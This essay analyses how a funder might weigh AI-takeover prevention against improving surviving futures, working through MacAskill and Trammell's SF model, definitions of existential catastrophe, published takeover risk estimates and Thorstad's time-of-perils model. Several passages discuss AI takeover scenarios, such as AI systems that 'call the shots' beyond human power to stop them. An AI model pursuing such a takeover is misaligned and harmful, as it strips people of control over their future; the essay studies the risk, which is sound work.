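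The last row looks perverse because a future full of torture counts as survival, since its value is far below zero, not near it. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a repost of the essay on the EA Forum, accepts this and treats the risk of such futures as lowering the value of surviving futures. That is consistent, but it means a funder can't assume that raising the chance of "survival" is good.

A future that stays permanently at 5% of the best feasible value is an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's wording. It counts as survival on MacAskill and Trammell's definition, because it is fifty times their threshold. Whether it is a catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition depends on what we expected beforehand. If we expected 8%, we have lost 3 points out of 8, or 37.5% of the expected value. They don't specify how large a "large fraction" is, so one could argue either way, though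 37.5% is below both figures Greaves suggests, which are 50% and 90%. We would lose more than 50% only if we had expected a future above 10% of the best feasible value, and more than 90% only if we had expected one above 50%.

If we had expected only 4%, ending up at 5% would be a slight improvement. Definitions based on expected value are therefore awkward for this debate, because the more pessimistic people are about the future, the fewer mediocre outcomes they can call catastrophes.

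### The disputed footnote of 2025

The statement for the EA Forum's debate week referred to total extinction. In a footnote, Tremlett explained that most of the value in expected futures probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter morally and flourish.

As MacAskill warned, this meant that most work on AI safety and alignment counted as improving surviving futures, although people usually present that work as preventing catastrophe. He expected that few people who properly understood the statement would agree with it. William Kiely complained that the footnote completely changed the statement's ordinary meaning. Another voter, Jelle Donders, leaned towards disagreeing, but would have leaned towards agreeing if the statement had been about existential risk instead of extinction.

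Once AI takeover was excluded, little extinction risk remained. Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century at much less than 1%, which limits how important preventing it could be. MacAskill thought the better question was whether we would pass a point of no return, for example if a disaster killed humans and most other mammals and high intelligence never evolved again. He put that at perhaps 1–5%. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought the remaining danger came mostly from future war. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90%, because he expected misaligned AI to wipe out the biosphere and didn't think such AI would count as life or matter morally. Much of the gap between 1% and 90% comes from these people counting different outcomes.

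Under Tremlett's proposed correction, a world of morally valuable digital minds would count as survival, but a world in which AI without consciousness or moral value had replaced us would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question, and that people might never agree on the answer. He also asked how the correction would treat an otherwise valueless AI system with some small part that mattered morally. In the symposium, MacAskill was at least 80% confident that an AI takeover would leave many conscious AIs, while Colbourn expected a single system with no consciousness. Under Tremlett's correction, they could agree on every physical detail of a takeover and still disagree about whether we had gone extinct.

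Cotton-Barratt preferred to build on a list of four activities that MacAskill had drawn up:

1. ensuring that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all;
2. making human-controlled futures better;
3. making AI-controlled futures better;
4. making human-controlled futures more likely.

He would have compared activities 1 and 4 with 2 and 3. This works much better for the foundation, because it puts the takeover researcher on one side and the values researcher on the other, and nobody has to decide whether the AI is conscious. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, similarly suggested comparing work to keep humans in final control of AI with work to make sure they use that control well.

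### Moral error as an existential risk

Bostrom's wording can shift work in the other direction. MacAskill calls it "moral error" when most future beings approve of their civilisation, but it has lost an enormous amount of value because they want the wrong things. They might, for example, fill the world with blissful beings who have no autonomy. This would be excellent if only pleasant experience matters, but a terrible waste if a good life also needs freedom and growth.

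Bostrom had described the same danger in 2013. He imagined a completely reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, we could choose a future that looked better than any other but was in fact dismally flawed. Bostrom called this a potentially serious existential risk.

If he is right, the values researcher works on existential risk too. In March 2025 MacAskill himself described moral error as an existential risk. But under the threshold he and Trammell published that August, a civilisation that made such an error would usually count as surviving. Maxime Riché, another participant in the debate week, argued that improving surviving futures is a way of reducing existential risk. On a broad enough definition of existential risk, almost everything the values researcher might do reduces it, and survival then wins the comparison by definition, without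 any new evidence about the future.

### Does the flourishing case win by relabelling?

A sceptic could make the opposite charge against MacAskill and Trammell. If they count most takeovers as surviving badly, they can treat preventing takeovers as work on flourishing and then conclude that flourishing matters more.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Trammell considered the charge while discussing aliens. Suppose AI with no moral value spreads through space and takes resources that aliens would have used well. Earth-originating life would then have made the universe much worse. Since only outcomes with a value near zero count as failures to survive, this one would count as survival. MacAskill and Trammell reject this result, writing that they don't want to win "simply by reclassifying attempts to prevent AI takeover". They instead measure value from a baseline in which valueless AI takes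 over and spreads, so that outcome has a value of zero and counts as a failure to survive.

This is a good answer for valueless AI, but it doesn't help with AI that creates a little value. A takeover worth 0.2% of the best future still counts as survival. In a footnote, MacAskill concedes that some AI takeovers and human coups count as survival and others don't, which can be unintuitive, but says that he and Trammell couldn't think of a better division. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided against it because the line is blurry and because a future that humans don't control may still have value, which they think some people should try to increase.

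Whether the charge matters depends on how good human-led futures would be. In the opening example they reached 80% of the best, and reclassifying takeover reversed the result. Suppose they reach only 10%, all else equal. If takeover counts as a failure to survive, preventing all such failures adds 3.5 points and perfecting the human-led futures adds 36. If takeover counts as survival, the gains are about 0.7 and 83.5 points. Flourishing is the bigger problem in both cases, although relabelling takeover as survival greatly exaggerates its lead. The charge therefore succeeds against people who expect human-led futures to be nearly as good as possible, but largely fails against those who accept the narrow-target premise.

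The foundation can protect itself with a simple rule: write down the definition before comparing anything, and keep AI takeover on the same side throughout. Since one of its candidates would work on preventing takeover, the natural choice is to count every takeover as a failure to survive, even if the AI creates something of value. It should then add that value back instead of treating it as zero:

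expected value = (chance of surviving × value if we survive) + (chance of failing × value if we fail)

The foundation can now ask what each researcher would change, and estimate the value of that change without settling what "survival" means. In the opening example, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human-led futures adds 0.75 points of expected value, and making human-led futures one point better adds 0.4. If human-led futures are worth only 10%, the same two changes add 0.05 and 0.4.

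## Comparing how much value is at stake

To compare its two candidates, the foundation needs to estimate the chance that we survive, the value of the future if we do, and its value if we don't. In Forethought's supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell use only the first two, which they call S (for Surviving) and F (for Flourishing, as a fraction of the best feasible future). In their "SF model", the expected value of the future is roughly S × F.

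### Deriving the SF model

The derivation has four steps, and most of them drop something from the sum.

1. Split all value into what comes before 2100 and what comes after. If longtermism is true, the later part matters so much more that the best action overall must also be close to the best for the later part. MacAskill and Trammell therefore ignore the earlier part.
2. Split the later part by whether we survive this century. Under their 0.1-point threshold, the futures in which we don't are worth almost nothing, so MacAskill and Trammell drop them.
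3. Split the surviving futures again, since a civilisation that reaches 2100 could still destroy itself later. One that lasted a few more centuries would achieve very little next to one that lasted a billion years, so they drop the futures that fail later. This leaves the chance of surviving this century × the chance of surviving afterwards × the value if we do both.
4. Assume that nothing we do now affects the chance of surviving afterwards. That chance then multiplies the value of every option by the same number and can't change their order, so they divide it out. What remains is S × F.

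For example, a civilisation that reaches 2100 might have only a 10% chance of lasting. The takeover researcher's work and the values researcher's work would then each be worth a tenth as much as if survival after 2100 were certain, so the foundation would still prefer the same candidate.

Assuming that failed futures are worth nothing slightly favours survival, because the foundation counts every AI takeover as a failure and some takeovers could lead to futures with some value. If failed futures were worth 2% of the best feasible future and surviving futures 10%, preventing a failure would gain 8 percentage points rather than 10.

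MacAskill and Trammell admit that the assumption about later centuries isn't strictly true. They think dropping it would strengthen their case, because work that makes later centuries safer looks more like improving surviving futures than preventing a catastrophe before 2100. This is plausible for better political institutions but less so for AI safety, since a reliable way to control very capable AI systems would presumably still be useful after 2100.

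They also assume that F is positive. If surviving futures were worse than nothing on average, with F at −5% for example, each extra percentage point of survival would lower the expected value of the future by 0.05 percentage points, and the foundation shouldn't hire the takeover researcher for the sake of the long run.

### Two measures of scale

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S by one percentage point brings this to 8.1%, a gain of 0.1 points, while raising F by one percentage point brings it to 8.8%, a gain of 0.8 points. In general, a one-point increase adds F points of expected value when made to S and S points when made to F. The same absolute increase therefore adds S/F times as much value when it goes to flourishing, which is 8 times as much in this example.

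They prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in what is missing. S is 20 points short of its ceiling and F is 90 points short. Cutting each shortfall by 1% raises S by 0.2 points and F by 0.9, which adds 0.02 and 0.72 points of expected value. Flourishing now wins by 36 to 1. The general formula is:

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S)

This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the cut, so it also holds for solving each problem completely. Ending all existential risk this century would raise the expected value from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points.

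According to Forethought's introductory essay, on these figures, raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as ending all the risk. Raising F to 12.5% while S stays at 80% gives an expected value of 10% (0.8 × 0.125), as does raising S to 100% while F stays at 10%. In general, F would have to rise to F/S to match the benefit of ending all the risk.

Both ratios pass 1 at exactly the same point, when S exceeds F. For S/F this is obvious. The proportional ratio is above 1 when

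S(1 − F) > F(1 − S)

Multiplying out gives S − SF > F − SF, and adding SF to both sides leaves S > F. To find out which problem is bigger, the foundation therefore only has to decide whether S or F is closer to 100%, and doesn't have to choose a measure.

It does have to choose one measure to say how much bigger. The proportional measure suits people who compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability, because they can multiply the value of solving 1% of a problem by the percentage that extra effort would solve. But it's easy to read too much into the 36, because nobody has shown that removing 1% of the shortfall in F is as easy as removing 1% of existential risk. In this example, it means raising F by 0.9 points, compared with 0.2 points for S.

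Because S and F multiply, raising one makes raising the other more valuable. If the takeover researcher and her colleagues raised S from 80% to 100%, each point of F would be worth one point of expected value instead of 0.8.

The possibility of aliens might widen the gap a little. MacAskill and Trammell think it about as likely as not that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. If they would, we should credit our civilisation only with the value it adds beyond what they would have produced. If that were 2 points, a surviving future worth 10 points would add 8 and the best feasible future, worth 100, would add 98. F would then fall from 10% to about 8%, and the proportional ratio would rise from 36 to 45. This change is small and rests on a speculative premise, and uncertainty about S and F themselves matters far more.

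### Averaging over the uncertainty

MacAskill and Trammell give three pairs of figures that they consider a reasonable range.

| S | F | Ratio for equal absolute changes | Ratio for equal proportional cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

Their version of the proportional table contains a slip. It is meant to list the gains from a 1% cut in each shortfall, but the last row gives 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are the gains from solving each problem completely. The correct figures are 0.000001 and 0.009801. The ratio is 9,801 in both cases.

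They lean towards the higher end of the range but are uncertain, so they conclude that flourishing is "on the order of 100x" larger in scale. They show no calculation for this figure, and the range alone doesn't determine it. If the foundation weights the three rows equally, it can get about 12, 187 or 3,400, depending on how it averages them.

To get 12, it averages the gains before dividing them. Completely solving the flourishing problem would gain 32.5, 90.25 or 98.01 points, an average of about 73.6. Completely solving the survival problem would gain 17.5, 0.25 or 0.01 points, an average of about 5.9. This is the right method for anyone who wants to maximise expected value, because every gain is in the same unit and the foundation simply asks which problem it would gain more from solving. (It has to correct the slip first. With the gains as printed, the answer comes out at about 530.)

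Almost all of the average gain from survival comes from the row with S at 65% and F at 50%, because it combines the highest risk with the best surviving futures. If the foundation thinks S and F are unrelated, it should average them separately, which gives a ratio of about 28.

The foundation multiplies the three ratios together and takes the cube root to get their geometric mean, 187. This amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. It gives no extra weight to the cases in which more value is at stake, so the foundation can't use it to work out where it can expect to gain most. The method would make sense if the rows were three rough guesses at a single ratio, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

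The simple average of the ratios is about 3,400. MacAskill correctly suggests in a footnote that the expected ratio may be larger than one's median estimate if one puts meaningful probability on the extreme figures. But the expected ratio is a bad guide. It would be a good one only if solving the survival problem were worth the same in every row, and its value ranges from 0.01 to 17.5 points. The ratio of 9,801 is so large mainly because survival has almost nothing left to gain in that row. If we instead average the size of the survival problem relative to flourishing, we get 0.18, which makes flourishing only about 5.5 times as large. Averaging the ratios is therefore an unreliable way to set a budget, since the result is 3,400 or 5.5 depending on which problem is in the numerator.

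Averaging the gains can still give a ratio of 100, but only if the foundation puts just 4.5% or so of its weight on the first row and splits the rest equally between the other two. It would have to be nearly certain that the first row's combination of existential risk around 35% and surviving futures half as good as possible is wrong. Some people are that confident, but for those who aren't, a ratio closer to 12 is a better starting point.

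### How likely is survival?

All of this depends on S, and estimates of S vary widely. When he announced the series, MacAskill cited a 4% chance of extinction this century from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and a 1% chance from a survey of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. He also cited Ord's figure of 16% for all existential risk. Only Ord's figure covers everything that counts as a failure to survive, because the other two leave out an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone.

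MacAskill has since said that he didn't mean to put much weight on the superforecasters. On the forum LessWrong, where he posts as wdmacaskill, he put the chance of locking in a near-worthless future a little below 20%. He puts existential risk from AI at 1–10%, depending on the exact definition.

Seth Herd, who works full-time on AI alignment, thinks this is far too optimistic. In a comment on Forethought's announcement, he argued that no estimate of disaster below 10% stands up to a detailed look at the problem of making something much smarter than we are and getting it right. He added that people become more pessimistic the longer they think about the problem, and that forecasters who have spent little time on it deserve less weight. Another commenter, Arepo, suspected a selection effect in which people who fear AI are more likely to go into the field, while those who find the arguments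 weak have little reason to publicise their views. Herd accepted that such effects exist but thought they explained only part of the pattern. He admitted that he had no study to cite for the pattern.

Will Aldred, who has worked full-time in forecasting, raised a different problem. He wrote that most people in his position trust superforecasters' long-range predictions much less than Arepo does. He quoted Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, who points out that nobody can practise on questions about the distant future, because the answers take decades to arrive. Habits that work on short-range questions may also fail on long-range ones. If a large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, we should expect to wait about 50 years for one. Until it comes, someone who always predicts almost no risk will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. Eli Lifland, a colleague of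 Sempere's, gives little weight to Metaculus's AI forecasts because the site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on many questions.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. The forecasts were about capabilities, not danger. But someone who expects powerful AI to arrive late will usually see less risk from it this century, so the superforecasters' 1% is probably too low.

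Recent estimates of the risk from AI disagree just as much:

- A panel of experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).
- Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).
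- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

The most alarming recent estimate comes from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*, in Forbes Australia. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press on without precautions that slow them down. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to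 EconoTimes (2026), *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, similarly summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if we go as fast as we can.

The foundation can't simply set S to 50% on this basis, because Christiano's figure depends on what the companies do and leaves out every risk after the next three years. He also defines a takeover by who has power. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as describing a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and any human who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military. Such systems might still create something of value, so not every takeover would lower S as MacAskill and Trammell define it. Still, if Christiano is roughly right about the danger, an S of 80% may be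 too high, and the foundation should test values of 50% and below.

Some people think such numbers are worthless. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number because the real question is too complicated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. They are right that nobody can calculate the risk of human extinction from past cases, since there are none. But this is as much a reason to doubt an estimate of 1% as one of 50%, and it is an even stronger reason to doubt estimates of F, since no forecast of F has ever been tested. The foundation still has to hire somebody, and it is better off trying a wide range of figures than pretending to have none.

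The table gives the proportional ratio for several values of S and F. A figure above 1 means that flourishing is the bigger problem.

| Chance of surviving | F = 5% | F = 10% | F = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (superforecasters, extinction only) | 1,881 | 891 | 99 |
| 96% (Metaculus, extinction only) | 456 | 216 | 24 |
| 84% (Ord) | 100 | 47 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 20% | 4.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

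With F at 10%, lowering the chance of survival from the superforecasters' figure to 50% cuts the ratio from 891 to 9. Flourishing is still the bigger problem even if the chance of survival is 20%, though only by 2.25 to 1. For equal absolute changes, the ratios are 5 and 2. MacAskill made this point in reply to Herd. If F is 10% or less, his argument holds as long as existential risk is below 90%, though he grants that it gets a lot weaker as the risk rises.

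High risk reverses the comparison only for people who are also fairly optimistic about futures in which we survive. With S at 20% and F at 50%, survival is four times as big a problem as flourishing. These views fit together for someone who thinks that controlling superhuman AI is by far the hardest task we face, and that people who managed it would probably go on to build something wonderful. That person should disagree with MacAskill about scale, as much because of F as because of the danger of AI.

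### From a whole problem to one researcher

Even a reliable ratio would only compare the value of solving one whole problem with the value of solving the other, and the one person the foundation can hire would solve only a small fraction of either. Suppose the takeover researcher would remove one hundred-thousandth of all existential risk, while the values researcher would remove one ten-millionth of the shortfall in flourishing. With S at 80% and F at 10%, the takeover researcher would do nearly three times as much good, although flourishing is the bigger problem by 36 to 1. She is the better choice whenever the fraction of her problem she would solve is more than 36 times the fraction he would solve of his. If S is only 50%, that threshold falls to nine times.

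## Adjusting for the kind of world an intervention rescues

All these figures assume that a world the takeover researcher saves would turn out as well, on average, as a world that never needed saving. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell, 2018) explains why it might not. Work to prevent a catastrophe affects the long run only in worlds where the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. Those worlds may be unusual, so the foundation needs to know how good their futures would be once the catastrophe is prevented.

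In Trammell's example, human nature may allow violence to keep declining until people live in peace for good, or anger and impulsiveness may always bring another world war. An asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful species as a violent one, so deflecting it saves an average world. Preventing nuclear war mostly saves violent worlds, because peaceful ones are in less danger. The risk of war acts as a fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family burn", if a permanently violent future would be worse than no future at all.

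One reader replied that human nature can change, so a war this century would reveal little about people in the distant future. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against his example, but said that other things, such as the direction of technology, could also link danger to a bad future. Another reader pointed out that nuclear war could start by accident. Trammell agreed that this makes preventing it more like deflecting asteroids, though the chance of deliberate war still makes the rescued worlds more likely to be violent.

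### The two-state example

In their supplement for Forethought, MacAskill and Trammell give a numerical example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19%, or badly run, with F at 1%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. Overall, the risk is 20% and the average F is 10%, as in their main illustration.

Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if our project hadn't prevented it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 are well run and 10 of those face a catastrophe, while 190 of the 500 badly run worlds do. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

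P(badly run, given a catastrophe) = (0.5 × 0.38) ÷ (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.19 ÷ 0.20 = 95%

The expected F of a rescued world is therefore 95% × 1% + 5% × 19%, or 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell conclude that raising S by one percentage point would be about a fifth as valuable as it first appeared.

The correction should be slightly bigger. F is meant to be the average over worlds that survive, and well-run worlds survive more often, so F is about 12% in this example. Using that figure for rescued worlds overstates their value more than sixfold. Ending all the risk would add 0.38 points of expected value, while perfecting every surviving future would add about 70. Flourishing would be the bigger problem by roughly 185 to 1 instead of 36 to 1.

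These numbers are only illustrative, and they make the well-run world both 19 times better and 19 times safer. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the project prevents the same share of catastrophes in both kinds of world, which may not hold for a takeover researcher's work. If careful AI companies use her methods and reckless ones mostly ignore them, she could remove as many percentage points of risk from the well-run world as from the badly run one. A world she rescued would then be equally likely to be either kind, and its expected F would be 10%.

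### Does danger go with a bad future?

MacAskill and Trammell give a reason why dangerous worlds might have better futures if takeover is avoided. Nobody knows how much AI capability a given amount of computing could produce. If the limit is very high, AI could reach dangerous levels sooner, which makes takeover more likely, but a civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Preventing a takeover would then be a sign that we live in a world with a high limit and a lot to gain. They still think dangerous worlds are probably worse on balance, though they call this debatable.

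Larks, a commenter on Forethought's announcement of the series, suggested a bigger reason. Competition between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress, but it also drives AI risk. A world under a single all-powerful government might therefore be safer but worse. MacAskill accepted this account of history, with caveats, but doubted that it is much of a guide to life after advanced AI. For example, free societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and he doesn't expect that to set them apart in future.

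MacAskill also suspects that our fear of autocracy misleads us about the very long run. If value is proportional to resources, a real chance of a near-best outcome can be better than a guarantee of a decent one. And if a great future has to get many things right at once, it may help to have one decision-maker who gets them all right or all wrong. If five things each have an even chance of going right, independent decisions get all five right one time in 32, while perfectly correlated decisions do so one time in two. Even so, MacAskill said he was torn and shared the presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies. His answer weakens Larks's objection but doesn't show that the safer worlds would be better.

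Ben West, another commenter, doubted that there was much of a link. His estimate of the danger depends on questions such as how hard alignment is, which has little to do with how well people run their society. MacAskill replied that we have to assume our action made the difference, which rules out worlds where alignment is impossibly hard. In the remaining worlds, somebody could reduce the risk but nobody else did, and he thinks those worlds are probably doing badly. This is convincing if the missing precaution was easy and obvious. It is less convincing for research, because even a sensible society could fail to solve a hard problem until one more good researcher came along.

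The table shows how MacAskill and Trammell's example changes with the link between danger and quality. In every row, the two kinds of world are equally likely, F is 19% in the better kind and 1% in the worse, and the overall risk is 20%.

| Assumption | Risk in the better world | Risk in the worse world | Average F of worlds that survive unaided | Expected F of a rescued world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
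| Original figures | 2% | 38% | 12% | 1.9% |
| Weaker link | 15% | 25% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| No link, as West suggests | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Reversed link, as Larks suggests | 30% | 10% | 8.9% | 14.5% |

The foundation should value survival work about a quarter less than the SF model suggests under the weaker link, and about 1.6 times as much as the model suggests under the reversed link. MacAskill calls the whole argument "a bit of a throwaway" but thinks it could matter a lot if it is right. Lukas Gloor, who commented on Trammell's post in 2022, often used this kind of reasoning but wasn't sure it ever led him to a useful conclusion. Without better evidence about the link, a modest discount seems more reasonable than a fivefold one, and the foundation should apply it mainly to dangers from recklessness or conflict.

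### Who would use the resources if we did not

Human extinction may also be less bad than it seems, because Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, which might be long enough for another species to build a civilisation. If the chance of that were 60%, and that civilisation's future would be as good as ours, preventing a pandemic that wiped out only humans would be worth 40% of what it first appeared to be.

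Aliens might also settle our part of the universe. MacAskill and Trammell adjust F for this possibility with a formula:

F = (f − fA/2) ÷ (f* − fA/2)

Here f is the expected value of our future and f* is the value of the best feasible one, both before we consider aliens. A is the fraction of our resources that aliens would use if we weren't there. MacAskill and Trammell assume that value is proportional to resources, and that the two civilisations would split any contested resources evenly and use them equally well. An A of 40% produces the fall in F from 10% to about 8% in the earlier example.

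On those assumptions, the formula seems to understate the effect. If A were 100%, aliens would replace us completely and our existence would add nothing, yet the formula would still give our future a value of half of f. It subtracts what aliens would lose to us but not what we would lose to them. If we subtract both, our future adds f × (1 − A). If A is 50%, preventing extinction is then worth half as much as in an empty universe. Making our civilisation better is worth three quarters as much, because we would still control three quarters of the resources.

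Preventing an AI takeover would also be worth three quarters as much if the AI systems created nothing of value but spread through space as we would. They would take the same resources from aliens, so stopping them would change how those resources are used, as improving our own civilisation would. Aliens therefore weaken the case for preventing pandemics but don't change the comparison between the foundation's two candidates.

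Riché estimates that other civilisations would recover more than 84% of the resources we would lose by going extinct. His estimate depends on evidential decision theory, under which we judge an action partly by what it tells us about the choices of others who think as we do. A universe with many civilisations probably contains more copies of us, so this theory gives such universes extra weight. The figure doesn't apply to people who count only what their own choice causes.

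Even if aliens did recover the resources, they might waste them. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Riché's series on the subject, therefore adds a separate hypothesis, that they would do about as much good with them as we would. If both hypotheses hold, longtermists may have reason to work less on preventing extinction and more on giving the civilisation we send into space good goals. People who care especially about humanity will reject this, though the philosopher Peter Singer might not. When the economist Tyler Cowen told him that he knew no utilitarians who would fight on the side of happier aliens, Singer said that he himself would.

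### Risk after this century

A rescued world still has to survive the centuries that follow. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) shows how much this matters with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, so at a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries.

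Surviving this century is worth v/r, which includes the value of this century and everything after it. If we cut this century's risk by a tenth, for example, our chance of surviving rises by r/10, so the gain is r/10 × v/r, which is v/10 whatever the risk is. Halving a risk of 20% therefore does as much good as halving a risk of 2%, and removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century.

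Thorstad thinks high risk makes survival work astronomically valuable only if we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall and stay low. The table gives his figures, in multiples of the value of one century, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
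|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that neither says much about how this would make us so much safer. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument, but objects that in the economic model behind it the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear catastrophe think it comes from new technology. In a later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, he concludes that reducing existential risk may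 still be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so.

In a footnote, however, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period. This is a serious gap, because many people in this debate expect AI to do so. MacAskill cites a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects aligned AI to block misaligned AI and AI police to enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman adds that we don't have to be sure of this, because a 50% chance of reaching such a safe state still gives civilisation about half the expected lifespan it would have if we were certain to reach it.

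JackM, commenting on Forethought's announcement, objected that surviving this century is the wrong target. JackM argued that we will eventually go extinct anyway if we don't reach existential security, and that we may be much further from security than from surviving until 2100. MacAskill replied that later risk discounts the value of surviving and flourishing equally, as the SF model already assumes.

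That holds only if rescued worlds are as safe after 2100 as other worlds, and he and Trammell suspect they aren't. If, in the two-state example, the well-run world has a 90% chance of lasting after this century and the badly run one has 30%, later risk reduces the expected value of a rescued world by 40%, but that of a world that survives unaided by only 12%. This strengthens MacAskill's case, but it depends on the same uncertain link between danger and bad management.

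People could also try to reduce later risk directly. MacAskill's example is helping people make wiser decisions, while Arepo suggested settling space. If three settlements each had an independent 1% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But the chances wouldn't be independent if the danger were a hostile AI that could reach all three.

JackM thought that reaching existential security would take a lot of coordination, so a world that reached it would be more likely to flourish. He admitted that a surveillance state might also reach it. If he is mostly right, the discount for rescued worlds applies to preventing a single catastrophe but not to making the world permanently safe.

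### Futures worse than nothing

Both worlds in the two-state example have positive value, but suppose the badly run world is instead worth −3% because it contains vast suffering. The average world that survives unaided is still worth about 10.5%, so survival looks good. But a rescued world is now worth −1.9% on average (5% × 19% − 95% × 3%), so saving it does harm. This happens whenever the badly run world is worth less than −1%. MacAskill and Trammell raise the possibility in a footnote, because worlds with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of threats and astronomical suffering. So the foundation can't rely on a positive F to show that raising S is good.

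JackM argued that this makes Flourishing the safer aim. He mentioned wild animal suffering, but MacAskill expects digital minds to matter far more. The sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so our solar system alone could hold over a billion times as many digital beings as wild animals. West replied that it is hard to find projects that reliably make the future better. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from harm, but they could soon outnumber humans and take power from us. MacAskill agreed with both commenters. Raising F is always good, but a project meant to raise it may fail or backfire.

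How bad the future looks also depends on how we weigh suffering against happiness. A future with ten units of happiness and one of suffering scores +9 for totalists, who add up all wellbeing, but −10 for someone who thinks suffering matters 20 times as much as happiness. In *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, Rozendal (2019) therefore makes the value of preventing extinction depend partly on how confident we are in totalism compared with views that give suffering more weight.

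Some people who aren't gloomy about the future are also concerned about suffering risks, or s-risks. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a defence of settling space, accepts that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's cosmic future.

A reader who gives suffering this much weight has good reason to put quality first. Raising S makes futures she thinks are bad more likely, while reducing the suffering in surviving futures helps however likely survival is. But she would aim to avoid the worst futures rather than reach the best, so she might hire a different values researcher than MacAskill would.

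She may also have reason to prevent some catastrophes. Rozendal expects a global catastrophe that doesn't cause extinction to make the long-term future worse. MacAskill thinks a nuclear war could leave a less democratic world, because it would destroy many of the leading democracies. An AI takeover wouldn't necessarily end suffering, since the AI systems might create digital minds of their own. Whether she should hire the takeover researcher depends on whether those systems would cause more suffering than humans would.

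## Testing the rule of only avoiding catastrophe

If Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is sound, the foundation can skip many of these estimates. The rule is that anyone pursuing the impartial good should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The foundation could then compare candidates by how much they reduce existential risk, without estimating how good the surviving futures are.

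In 2003 Bostrom wrote that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing and are neutral about risk should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". By 2013 he was more cautious: "At best, maxipok is a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion." In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule can mislead even people who care only about the far future. They think it can lead longtermists to pass over better projects and sometimes to do harm.

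### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which we waste the time or money. P₀ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and K₀ is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities if we take the action. If we measure value from the level a catastrophe would leave, the action adds

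(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

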